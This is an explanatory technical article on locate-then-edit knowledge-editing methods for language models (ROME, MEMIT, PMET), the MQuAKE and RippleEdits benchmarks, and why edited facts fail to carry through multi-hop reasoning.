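# Locate-then-edit methods redesigned for multi-hop reasoning in language models

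## How locate-then-edit writes a fact, and what a multi-hop question requires

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Some of a model's facts are wrong from the start and others become outdated after its training data ends, but retraining a large model to fix a handful of them is far too expensive. Locate-then-edit methods, which took shape in 2022, identify the layers that seem to hold a fact, then compute a small change to those layers' weights and add it directly. The edited model usually gives the new answer when asked for the fact directly, but often gives the old one when a question depends on the fact indirectly. Since 2024, several groups have redesigned the methods to close that gap.

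Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give an example that we will use throughout. They take the fact triple (Spain, capital, Madrid), which lists a subject, a relation and an object, and change the object to Hartford. The edited model completes "The capital city of Spain is" with "Hartford", but it still completes "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" with "Madrid". This happens because of where the edit sits in the model's computation and what has to happen there before the edit has any effect.

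### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, has 28. Both are old and small by today's standards, but much of the research on editing uses them.

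A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: the vector at one token receives information from the vectors at earlier tokens, never from later ones. The second part is the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), also known as the feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector on its own, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each adds its output to it, so that at every position

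h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) the attention output and m(l) the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a shared channel through which all the components exchange information. A vector added in layer 5 is still available in layer 20. The reverse does not hold. Layer 5 cannot use anything that the model only works out in layer 20, and that one-way order matters a great deal for questions with several steps.

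The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the final layer of the prompt's last token. In "The capital city of Spain is", information about Spain that the model retrieves at the token "Spain" can therefore affect the answer only after attention moves it to the token "is".

### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The first, W_in, expands the incoming vector h, typically to four times its length. A simple non-linear function σ then passes on some of the resulting numbers and suppresses others, which gives a vector k. The output matrix W brings k back to the original length, producing the layer's output m. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, k = σ(W_in h) and m = W k.

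In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that this arrangement works as a memory. In their account, each row of the first matrix is a key that detects some pattern in the text so far, and the corresponding row of the second is a value that favours certain next words. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the text. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model by sampling 160 keys and collecting the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one recurring pattern for every key. For example, one key in the lower layers responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

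The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key in only up to 3.5 percent of cases, though this is far above the chance rate of 0.0004 percent. A typical input activates hundreds of these memories in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a set of key-value memories.

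Locate-then-edit methods use a coarser version of this picture, in which the whole vector k that enters the output matrix W is one key and the whole vector W k that comes out is its value. To change a fact, they find the key that the subject produces and alter W so that this key returns a different value.

### ROME: finding the place

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the first of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They based it on an experiment they call causal tracing, in which they run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they leave the prompt unchanged and record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they add the same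 noise but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent. Putting back a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, restored 8.7 percentage points on average. Vectors in the late layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the output. The effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token was the new finding.

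To see which component was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noisy state, restoring vectors in the lowest layers lost its effect; freezing attention made no comparable difference. They therefore proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add memorised information about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

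These methods locate a fact only approximately. Restoring the output of one MLP layer alone did almost nothing, so the 6.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. The decisive token is usually the subject's last, but for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows".

### ROME: writing the fact

Given a layer, ROME needs a key, a value and a way to join them. Meng and colleagues use layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

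The key comes from the subject. For the Spanish example, the method would run the model on about twenty short texts, each with a random beginning followed by "Spain", record the vector k at the last token of "Spain" in the chosen layer, and average these vectors to get k\*. The random beginnings make the key less dependent on context; without them, the method's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Because none of these texts mentions capitals, the key represents Spain but not the relation.

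ROME finds the value by replacing the MLP output at the subject's last token with a free vector z and adjusting z by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes z in the direction that lowers an error. The first of the error's two terms falls as "Hartford" becomes more probable after "The capital city of Spain is", again with various random beginnings. The second grows if the model's continuations of "Spain is a" drift from what they were, which discourages edits that stop the model from treating Spain as a country. The search yields v\* after at most twenty steps, before any weights are changed.

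Last comes the change to the matrix. Suppose that training left W as the best least-squares fit between all its old keys, stacked as the columns of a matrix K, and their values V. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that keeps ‖ŴK − V‖ as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. The old matrix obeys W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, and subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ. Hence

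Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The added term is a column times a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. C is the uncentred covariance of the old keys and describes the directions in which they tend to point. Nobody has the full list of old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors that the model produces on Wikipedia text. One edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single graphics card.

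"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME one edit at a time. Almost all later work uses two of its measures, efficacy and specificity. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new object when asked directly. Specificity is the share of neighbouring facts that an edit leaves unchanged. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours are other things in Paris, such as the Louvre. On GPT-2 XL, ROME had an efficacy of 100.0 percent and a specificity of 75.4 percent, compared with 78.1 percent for the unedited model. The edited model also gave the new fact for 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer matched ROME's efficacy but reduced specificity to 40.4 percent.

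The efficacy figure can overstate how often the edited model would produce the new object, because CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new object is now more probable than the old one, even if another word is more probable than both. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, the new object has to be the model's top prediction, so figures from the two datasets are not comparable.

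Meng and colleagues argue that these results confirm that the fact was stored where causal tracing pointed, because edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes this inference, and He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, cite it for the finding that edit success does not correlate with the traced location of a fact. An edit can evidently override an old fact from a layer that never stored it. That is enough if the model only has to answer a direct question correctly, but a successful edit may not replace everything the model had stored.

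### A two-by-two example

For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that W maps every key to itself before the edit. Let the key be (1, 0) and the new value (0, 2). Then Λ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
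| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | 0.6 |

The edited key returns its new value and the key at right angles to it is untouched. The third key shares a component of 0.6 with the edited one, so it receives 0.6 of the shift (−1, 2), and with these numbers it happens to land exactly on the new value. In general a key k receives the shift v\* − Wk\* multiplied by

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

and the formula contains no test of whether k has anything to do with the edited fact. Overlap between the vectors is all that counts. An edit therefore misses a query that ought to trigger it if the query's key points elsewhere, and it spills onto an unrelated subject if that subject's key happens to point the same way.

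The matrix C can reduce the spill but not eliminate it. Suppose the two coordinates of ordinary keys tend to rise together, so that C has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The key (0.6, 0.8) now receives 0.2 of the shift instead of 0.6, but the key (0, 1), which received none before, receives −0.5. The update now does less damage in directions where ordinary text produces many keys and more in directions where it produces few.

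In real models, even rewording a question reduces the overlap. He et al. took 500 facts and computed the subject's key in GPT-J from both the original editing prompt and a rephrased version. They compared the two keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and edits also became less successful on rephrased questions. Cosine similarity ignores C, so it only approximates the share in the formula, but the results suggest that edits at deeper layers depend more on the wording.

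An edit can also affect other facts about the subject, because the key doesn't specify the relation. Every prompt that names Spain produces roughly the same key at "Spain", whether it asks about the capital or the currency, and so retrieves the altered value. The "Spain is a" term in the search reduces this effect but doesn't rule it out. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

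### MEMIT and PMET: many edits over a range of layers

ROME writes one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that when ROME is applied repeatedly to GPT-J, its performance begins to deteriorate at around 32 edits. The paper's own method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the changes across several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing indicated that the MLP layers play a large role.

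For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to search for a vector z that makes the model produce the new object when z replaces the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 8. The six MLP layers from 3 to 8 must together add the difference between z and the current residual stream. MEMIT updates these layers in order, starting with layer 3. It assigns layer l a fraction 1/(8 − l + 1) of the remaining difference, so layer 3 takes a sixth, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 the remainder. It reruns the model after each update because changing one layer alters the keys in the next.

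Within a layer, MEMIT stacks the keys of all the new facts as the columns of a matrix K, and the additions it wants for them as the columns of R. It then minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together, which leads to

Δ = R Kᵀ(C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

for the change to the output matrix. C₀ plays the role of ROME's C, scaled by a factor, typically 15,000, that sets how heavily the old associations weigh against the new. The derivation resembles ROME's, with one difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) singles out: ROME forces the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT only counts a miss as one more error to keep small. That relaxation is what allows a closed-form solution for a whole batch.

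In the two-by-two example, with C₀ set to the identity, applying MEMIT's formula once makes the key (1, 0) return (0.5, 1), halfway between the old value and the new. Meng and colleagues suspect that MEMIT's softer condition explains why ROME generalizes slightly better to rephrased prompts when there are few edits.

PMET (Li et al., 2023) keeps MEMIT's formula for Δ but changes what goes into it. MEMIT's target z describes the whole residual stream, to which attention and all earlier layers contribute, but MEMIT changes only MLP weights to reach it. PMET instead searches for additions to the attention output and the MLP output at the same time, then discards the attention addition and writes only the MLP addition into the weights. To justify leaving the attention weights unchanged, Li and colleagues point out that in GPT-J the MLP's contribution settles after about layer 15 while attention's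 keeps changing. They take this as a sign that attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, but it is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A direct test gives better support for leaving the attention weights unchanged, since updating them as well raised the score on rephrased prompts by 0.7 points but lowered specificity by 2.8 points.

PMET also divides the gap by the square root of the number of layers left, where MEMIT divides by the number itself. The first of six layers thus aims to close about 41 percent of the gap, where MEMIT's aims at 17. Li and colleagues report these results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, all in percent:

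| Method | Efficacy | Rephrased prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| PMET with MEMIT's even division | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

The last two rows show that a stronger edit makes the new fact hold up better under rewording but disturbs more neighbouring facts. This trade-off recurs in some form whenever someone strengthens an edit.

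All of this happens in the early layers. Layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J are in the first third of its 28 layers, and *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) runs PMET at layers 5 to 10, with settings carried over from Llama 2 to newer models of similar size and depth.

### What the Barcelona question asks of the model

A multi-hop question requires two or more chained facts to answer, but names only the subject of the first. Answering the Barcelona question requires (Barcelona, country, Spain) and then (Spain, capital, Hartford). Spain links the two hops but doesn't appear in the question. Such an unnamed link is called a bridge entity or, in some papers, the implicit subject.

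Where the edited fact falls in the chain greatly affects whether the model can answer a multi-hop question. Zhang and colleagues pair the Barcelona question with another one about the same edit: "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is". This is a first-hop edit because the question names the subject of the edited fact, Spain. The token "Spain" produces a key close to k\*, so the edited layers return the new value much as they would for a direct question. The model then has to recall Hartford's mayor, a fact the edit didn't change. A sample from the ROME experiments shows that this can work. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings.

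In the Barcelona question, the same change is a later-hop edit, meaning that the edited fact's subject is a bridge entity. The prompt contains no token "Spain", and at the last token of "Barcelona" the edited layers receive Barcelona's key. A good edit should not change the output for that key, because a method that returned Hartford for every Spanish city would fail on specificity.

The edit can therefore help only if the model first works out "Spain" internally and then looks up its capital in weights that contain the change. Both conditions are doubtful. The vector that represents Spain may form at another position, such as the prompt's last token, and may not produce the same key as the written word. It may also form too late. If "Spain" emerges only above layer 8, the edited layers have already run at that position, and the lookup happens in higher MLP layers, whose weights are unchanged.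 The model may also have memorised a direct link from Barcelona to Madrid that bypasses Spain. Zhang and colleagues mention such shortcuts as one strategy a model could use, and editing Spain's entry would not change them.

Multi-hop accuracy measures the share of multi-hop questions that the model answers as the edited fact requires. For the Barcelona question, "Hartford" counts as correct and "Madrid" as wrong, even though Madrid is the real capital of Spain. Efficacy can be near 100 percent while multi-hop accuracy is close to zero, and MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark, tests for this gap.

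The form of the prompt also affects the score. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, can supply the missing word. Once the model has written "Spain", the low layers compute that token's key, and the task is nearly the direct question again. Scores with and without written steps therefore measure different abilities. He and colleagues wanted to study the reasoning inside the network, so they discouraged written steps by placing example questions with only their answers before each question.

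In the 2023 paper that introduced PMET, Li and colleagues acknowledged that models edited with PMET or MEMIT cannot reason with the edited knowledge. For example, a model edited to name Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the UK might still state that the prime minister of England is "British, not Indian".

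## Why edited facts went missing from chains, 2023 to 2024

Two benchmarks from 2023 showed that edited models often fail to use a new fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning. In 2024, two studies of the computation inside the model suggested that this happens because the later steps of a chain take place in layers that the editing methods do not change.

### MQuAKE and its scores

Most work on the problem reports multi-hop accuracy on the benchmark that *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe its construction in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. *MQuAKE* took 37 relations and the most common 20 percent of entities from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and used them to build chains of two, three or four facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. For the counterfactual part, it changed at least one fact in every chain to a false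 one and recorded the answer that should follow. GPT-3.5 then worded each chain as a question in three ways.

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives an example with two edits. The first changes Lou Pearlman's citizenship from the United States to India, and the second changes the capital of India from New Delhi to Taloga. Together they change the correct answer to "What is the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman belonged?" from Washington to Taloga. The original chain never passes through India, so the model has to follow the first edit to India, a new bridge entity, and then apply the second.

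The counterfactual part contains 9,218 such cases, but most researchers use a sample of 3,000, with 1,000 chains of each length. In that sample, 1,093 cases have a single edit and 268 have four. A smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes over time. A model gets credit for a case if it answers any of the three wordings correctly.

Even so, the first published version of *MQuAKE* reported that GPT-J answered only 7.6 percent of the multi-hop questions after editing with ROME, compared with 43.4 percent before. The difference isn't simply a loss of ability, because the score before editing counts old answers and the score after it counts new ones. But the higher score shows that GPT-J can follow many of these chains.

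Chain-of-thought prompting helped, but not enough. Zhang and colleagues report these scores, in percent, for GPT-J with this prompting. The top row again shows scores for old answers.

| Model | All cases | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.8 | 48.9 | 30.7 | 48.9 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 48.5 |
| ROME | 18.1 | 33.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
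| MEMIT | 12.3 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 20.5 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

The number of edits affects scores more consistently than the length of the chain does. Both methods, like the unedited model, do slightly better on four hops than on three. But their scores fall with every additional edit, while the unedited model's rise. A chain with four edits has only one first-hop edit, so the model must also apply three later-hop edits to reach the right answer.

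A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned correctly. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore added a stricter measure, hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer matches the intended chain. This measure works only for methods that break a question into written subquestions, so it can't check reasoning that stays inside the network.

### The compositional tests of RippleEdits

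In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that covers more kinds of consequence. They change or add one fact and test others within two hops of it. Two of their six criteria concern chains. The edited fact is the first hop in Compositionality I and the second hop in Compositionality II. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Compositionality I covers the profession of Prince's sibling, and Compositionality II covers the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, where Prince is the bridge entity.

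Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. With GPT-2, this left 29 percent of the questions about recent facts and 71 percent of those about popular entities. Averaged over their benchmark's three subsets, GPT-2 scored 37.9 percent on Compositionality I and 37.7 percent on Compositionality II after ROME edits, and 35.3 and 39.1 percent after MEMIT edits. MQuAKE also leaves out chains containing facts that GPT-J couldn't recall, but it doesn't exclude failed edits, so its scores count failed edits as well as failures of chaining.

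These results show no disadvantage for later-hop edits, which is hard to reconcile with the large disadvantage Zhang and colleagues later found in GPT-J. The models and editing methods differ, but the scoring may also contribute to the discrepancy. Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and counted the answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere. In Compositionality II, the right name is the new object. An edit that made the model mention the new object too readily around related names could therefore score well even if the model chained no facts together.

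Cohen and colleagues also looked at 200 questions that GPT-2 got wrong after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer to 27 percent of them, declined to answer 31 percent, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text for 42 percent. The questions came from the whole benchmark, so they don't show how often the old answer survives in chains, but they do show that edits can fail in other ways.

Putting a new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, helps show whether a failure comes from the edit or from the model's reasoning. Cohen and colleagues did this by introducing the fact with the words "Imagine that". With LLaMA 7B, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *RIPPLECOT* that the same approach gave GPT-J 67.2 percent on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, compared with 18.1 percent for ROME. On RippleEdits, however, GPT-J did worse with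 the prompt than with ROME, at 26.1 against 48.4 percent. The prompt is therefore not always better, but on MQuAKE at least, GPT-J can often chain a new fact it has just read. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in how the edit stores the fact.

### Faulty questions and corrected versions

MQuAKE contains many errors. *DeepEdit* (2024) reported that when the edits from all 3,000 sampled cases are applied together, edits from other cases make the recorded answers to 998 of them wrong. Zhong and colleagues later audited the whole benchmark and gave an example of such a conflict. One case changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. Another case also depends on Helsinki's official language, but its recorded answer assumes Finnish. A model that applies both sets of edits will be marked wrong on the second case.

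The number of conflicts depends on how many cases are edited into the same model. Zhong and colleagues found no conflicts among edited cases when they edited one case at a time, 14 when they edited 100 and 265 when they edited 1,000. Edits also conflict with cases that researchers leave unedited, and editing 100 cases affected 2,013 of the 3,000 in the sample. Conflicts with unedited cases don't affect most published scores, which cover only edited cases, but they would distort any test on the same benchmark of whether other chains remain intact.

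Other errors occur regardless of the number of edits. In 672 of the 3,000 sampled cases, all three wordings of the question omit part of the chain. For example, one case is meant to require the religious affiliation of Albert Mohler's employer, but every wording asks for Mohler's own religion, which an edit to his employer should not change. The audit also found four duplicate cases in the sample and three cases that contradict one another about whether Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang.

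The MQuAKE team released a corrected sample, MQuAKE-CF-3K-V2, which removes the conflicts between edited cases. According to Zhong and colleagues, it still has 633 cases with incomplete questions and 17 duplicates, and it no longer has equal numbers of cases for each chain length. Their own version, MQuAKE-Remastered, keeps the full size. They used a newer language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to rewrite the questions, and wrote a program that hides conflicting edits whenever it tests a case. This works for methods that store edits as text outside the model, which can leave out a stored fact for one question and restore it for the next. Locate-then-edit methods would have to change the weights again to do this, so Zhong and colleagues assembled a separate set of 6,334 cases for them.

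The corrections matter most for methods that already do well. Zhong and colleagues tested two methods that keep edited facts outside the model, using Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases. MeLLo, which *MQuAKE* had introduced, scored 14.4 percent on the original sample and 14.6 percent on the remastered one. Zhong and colleagues' own method, GWalk, rose from 36.1 to 57.4 percent. A corrected answer key can help only a model whose answers were already right, so errors in the key are unlikely to be the main reason ROME and MEMIT scored low.

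MEMIT's results with larger batches support this. Zhao and colleagues report that its accuracy on GPT-J was 12.3 percent with one edited case, 8.1 percent with 1,000 and 1.8 percent with 3,000. If the conflicts in the largest batch had only removed a third of the correct answers, accuracy with 3,000 cases would have been about 8 percent.

No single version of MQuAKE has replaced the others. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* uses the 3,000-case benchmark, while He and colleagues selected their own two-hop questions in 2026, 240 with the edit in the first hop and 359 with it in the second. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when both papers call their benchmark MQuAKE.

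### Where a model takes each step

Benchmarks can show that an edit fails in a chain but not where in the model it fails. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how unedited models answer two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata and tested six models on them, from the LLaMA and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

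The researchers dropped a full prompt if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", because it could have reached the answer without identifying Lennon. They collected two groups of the remaining prompts for each model. In the first group, the model answered both the full prompt and its first hop correctly. In the second, it knew each fact separately but answered the full prompt incorrectly.

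To find out what a vector represents, Biran and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes. They copied the vector from the two-hop prompt into a second prompt containing several names, each followed by a short description. This pattern leads the model to name and describe whatever entity the vector represents. If the model wrote "John Lennon", they counted the vector as encoding him. They tried copying the vector into every layer of the second prompt and generated three continuations each time, so the test is lenient.

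The bridge entity was readable at the subject's last token (here, the end of "Imagine") in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and the group. It appeared mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared at the prompt's last token, usually in later layers. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable when the model answered correctly. The last two columns cover an experiment on the prompts that the models got wrong.

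| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at subject | Answer at end of prompt | Failures repaired at subject | Failures repaired at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
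| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

The result of the first hop has to reach the end of the prompt. Biran and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between the position where the first hop is resolved and the prompt's last token, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the model's output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. In 71 to 97 percent of cases, at least one of their tests detected information moving between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers.

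A chain can fail because the model can't start looking up Lennon's spouse until it has identified Lennon, and by then the signal may have passed the layers that store the fact. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so a late appearance at the subject can't explain every case.

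Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a method called back-patching. They run a prompt that the model gets wrong and record the vector at one position in some layer, say layer 15. They then rerun the prompt, but insert that vector at the same position in an earlier layer, say layer 6, and let the model continue. The vector passes through layers 7 to 15 a second time, with the results of the first pass already in it. If those layers hold the missing fact, the model has another chance to retrieve it.

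At least one such patch produced the correct answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failures. This fits the explanation well, but the figures are best read as upper limits, because a 32-layer model offers nearly 500 combinations of source and target layer and one success was enough. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work. They expect chain-of-thought prompting to be far more effective.

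These results support the suspicion that the second hop can happen above the edited layers. Biran and colleagues studied facts that models had learned in training, which may be stored in several places, whereas MEMIT and PMET write a new fact only into early layers.

### Finding the bridge entity in GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues examined this possibility in October 2024, using GPT-J and MQuAKE prompts that the unedited model could complete correctly. They compared two-hop prompts with single-hop prompts about the same kind of facts, focusing on each prompt's last token.

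They first used the logit lens, a way of reading an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final one. A transformer ends by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the vector h(l) at an earlier layer:

p(l) = softmax(W_U h(l))

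This gives the probability of "Spain" and of "Madrid" after each layer for the Barcelona prompt. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each token's probabilities across the layers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. In two-hop prompts, the bridge entity's probability peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer's at layers 21 to 24. In single-hop prompts, where the subject is already in the text, they found no comparable peak for the subject before the answer's probability began to rise.

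The rescaling makes the order of events easy to see but hides how large the probabilities are. A token whose probability never exceeds one in a thousand still reaches 1. The lens also detects only information that already points toward an output word. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find bridge entities in early layers where the same kind of projection did not rank them among the top tokens. The lens readings therefore can't establish that information is absent or that the model uses it.

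The order of the peaks may not hold for every model either. In three of the six models Biran and colleagues tested, the bridge entity first became readable at the prompt's last token in a later layer, on average, than the answer did. The comparison is rough because each average covers only the cases in which they could read out that entity, but it suggests that a model may not always need "Spain" to be readable at the last token before it retrieves "Madrid".

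To test whether GPT-J uses the bridge entity, Zhang and colleagues removed it and watched what happened to the answer. At a chosen layer, they took the logits s = W_U h and made a new list s\*, in which the tokens of the bridge entity had the lowest score in the vocabulary and every other token kept its score. They then looked for the change to the vector that would come closest to producing this list:

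Δh = argmin ‖W_U(h + Δh) − s\*‖²

They added Δh to the residual stream, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the answer's final probability fell. As a control, they did the same with a random token that was neither the bridge entity nor the answer.

Related words have similar vectors, so suppressing "Spain" can also suppress "Madrid", even if the model never uses Spain to find Madrid. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by adding back enough of the answer's vector to keep its probability unchanged at the layer where they intervened. Any later drop in that probability should then come from what the remaining layers do with the altered vector.

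Removing the bridge entity from the residual stream lowered the answer's probability most clearly at layers 17 to 19, just after the bridge entity's peak. Removing a random token had no significant effect at any layer. In single-hop prompts, removing the subject at the prompt's last token made little difference beyond the input layer. These removals are better evidence than the logit lens alone because they link the bridge entity to the final output. A stricter control would have removed a related but irrelevant entity, such as another country, to test whether the effect depends on Spain specifically.

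Zhang and colleagues then applied the same procedure to the MLP outputs and found an effect at layers 17 to 21, again with almost none for the control. They concluded that the model uses the bridge entity to retrieve the answer from these deeper MLP layers. This experiment is harder to interpret because, according to their equations, they altered the output of an MLP layer and then read the answer's probability from that same output, with no further computation in between. The effect could then reflect the similarity between words such as "Spain" and "Madrid", which a random token would not reveal. The caption of their single-hop version refers instead to the MLP's input. Altering the input would test what the layer retrieves, but it is unclear from the description which of the two they altered. Patching experiments in 2026 again examined what the second hop reads.

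### First-hop and later-hop edits compared

If the second hop draws on layers around 17 to 21, an edit to layers 3 to 8 should work when the edited fact comes first in the chain and fail when it comes later. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET. They drew two sets of about 300 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, one with first-hop edits and one with later-hop edits, and posed each question in two forms, as a direct question and as a cloze prompt (an unfinished sentence for the model to complete). The table shows accuracy in percent, measured against the old answers for the unedited model and the new answers for PMET.

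| Edit and prompt format | Unedited model | After PMET |
|---|---|---|
| First-hop edit, question | 50.62 | 64.29 |
| First-hop edit, cloze | 20.31 | 43.37 |
| Later-hop edit, question | 41.72 | 2.93 |
| Later-hop edit, cloze | 18.63 | 4.60 |

With about 300 questions in each set, 2.93 percent is roughly nine correct answers. The unedited model had more trouble with cloze prompts than with questions, but the difference between first-hop and later-hop edits is large in both formats. General weakness at two-hop reasoning can't explain this difference, since the unedited model did only somewhat worse on the later-hop set. Incomplete questions can't explain it either, since they affect less than a quarter of the cases in the MQuAKE sample.

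After first-hop edits, the model scored higher than the unedited model. The new answers depend on different facts, such as Hartford's mayor instead of Madrid's, and some of these may be easier to recall, so the higher score doesn't show that editing improved the model's reasoning.

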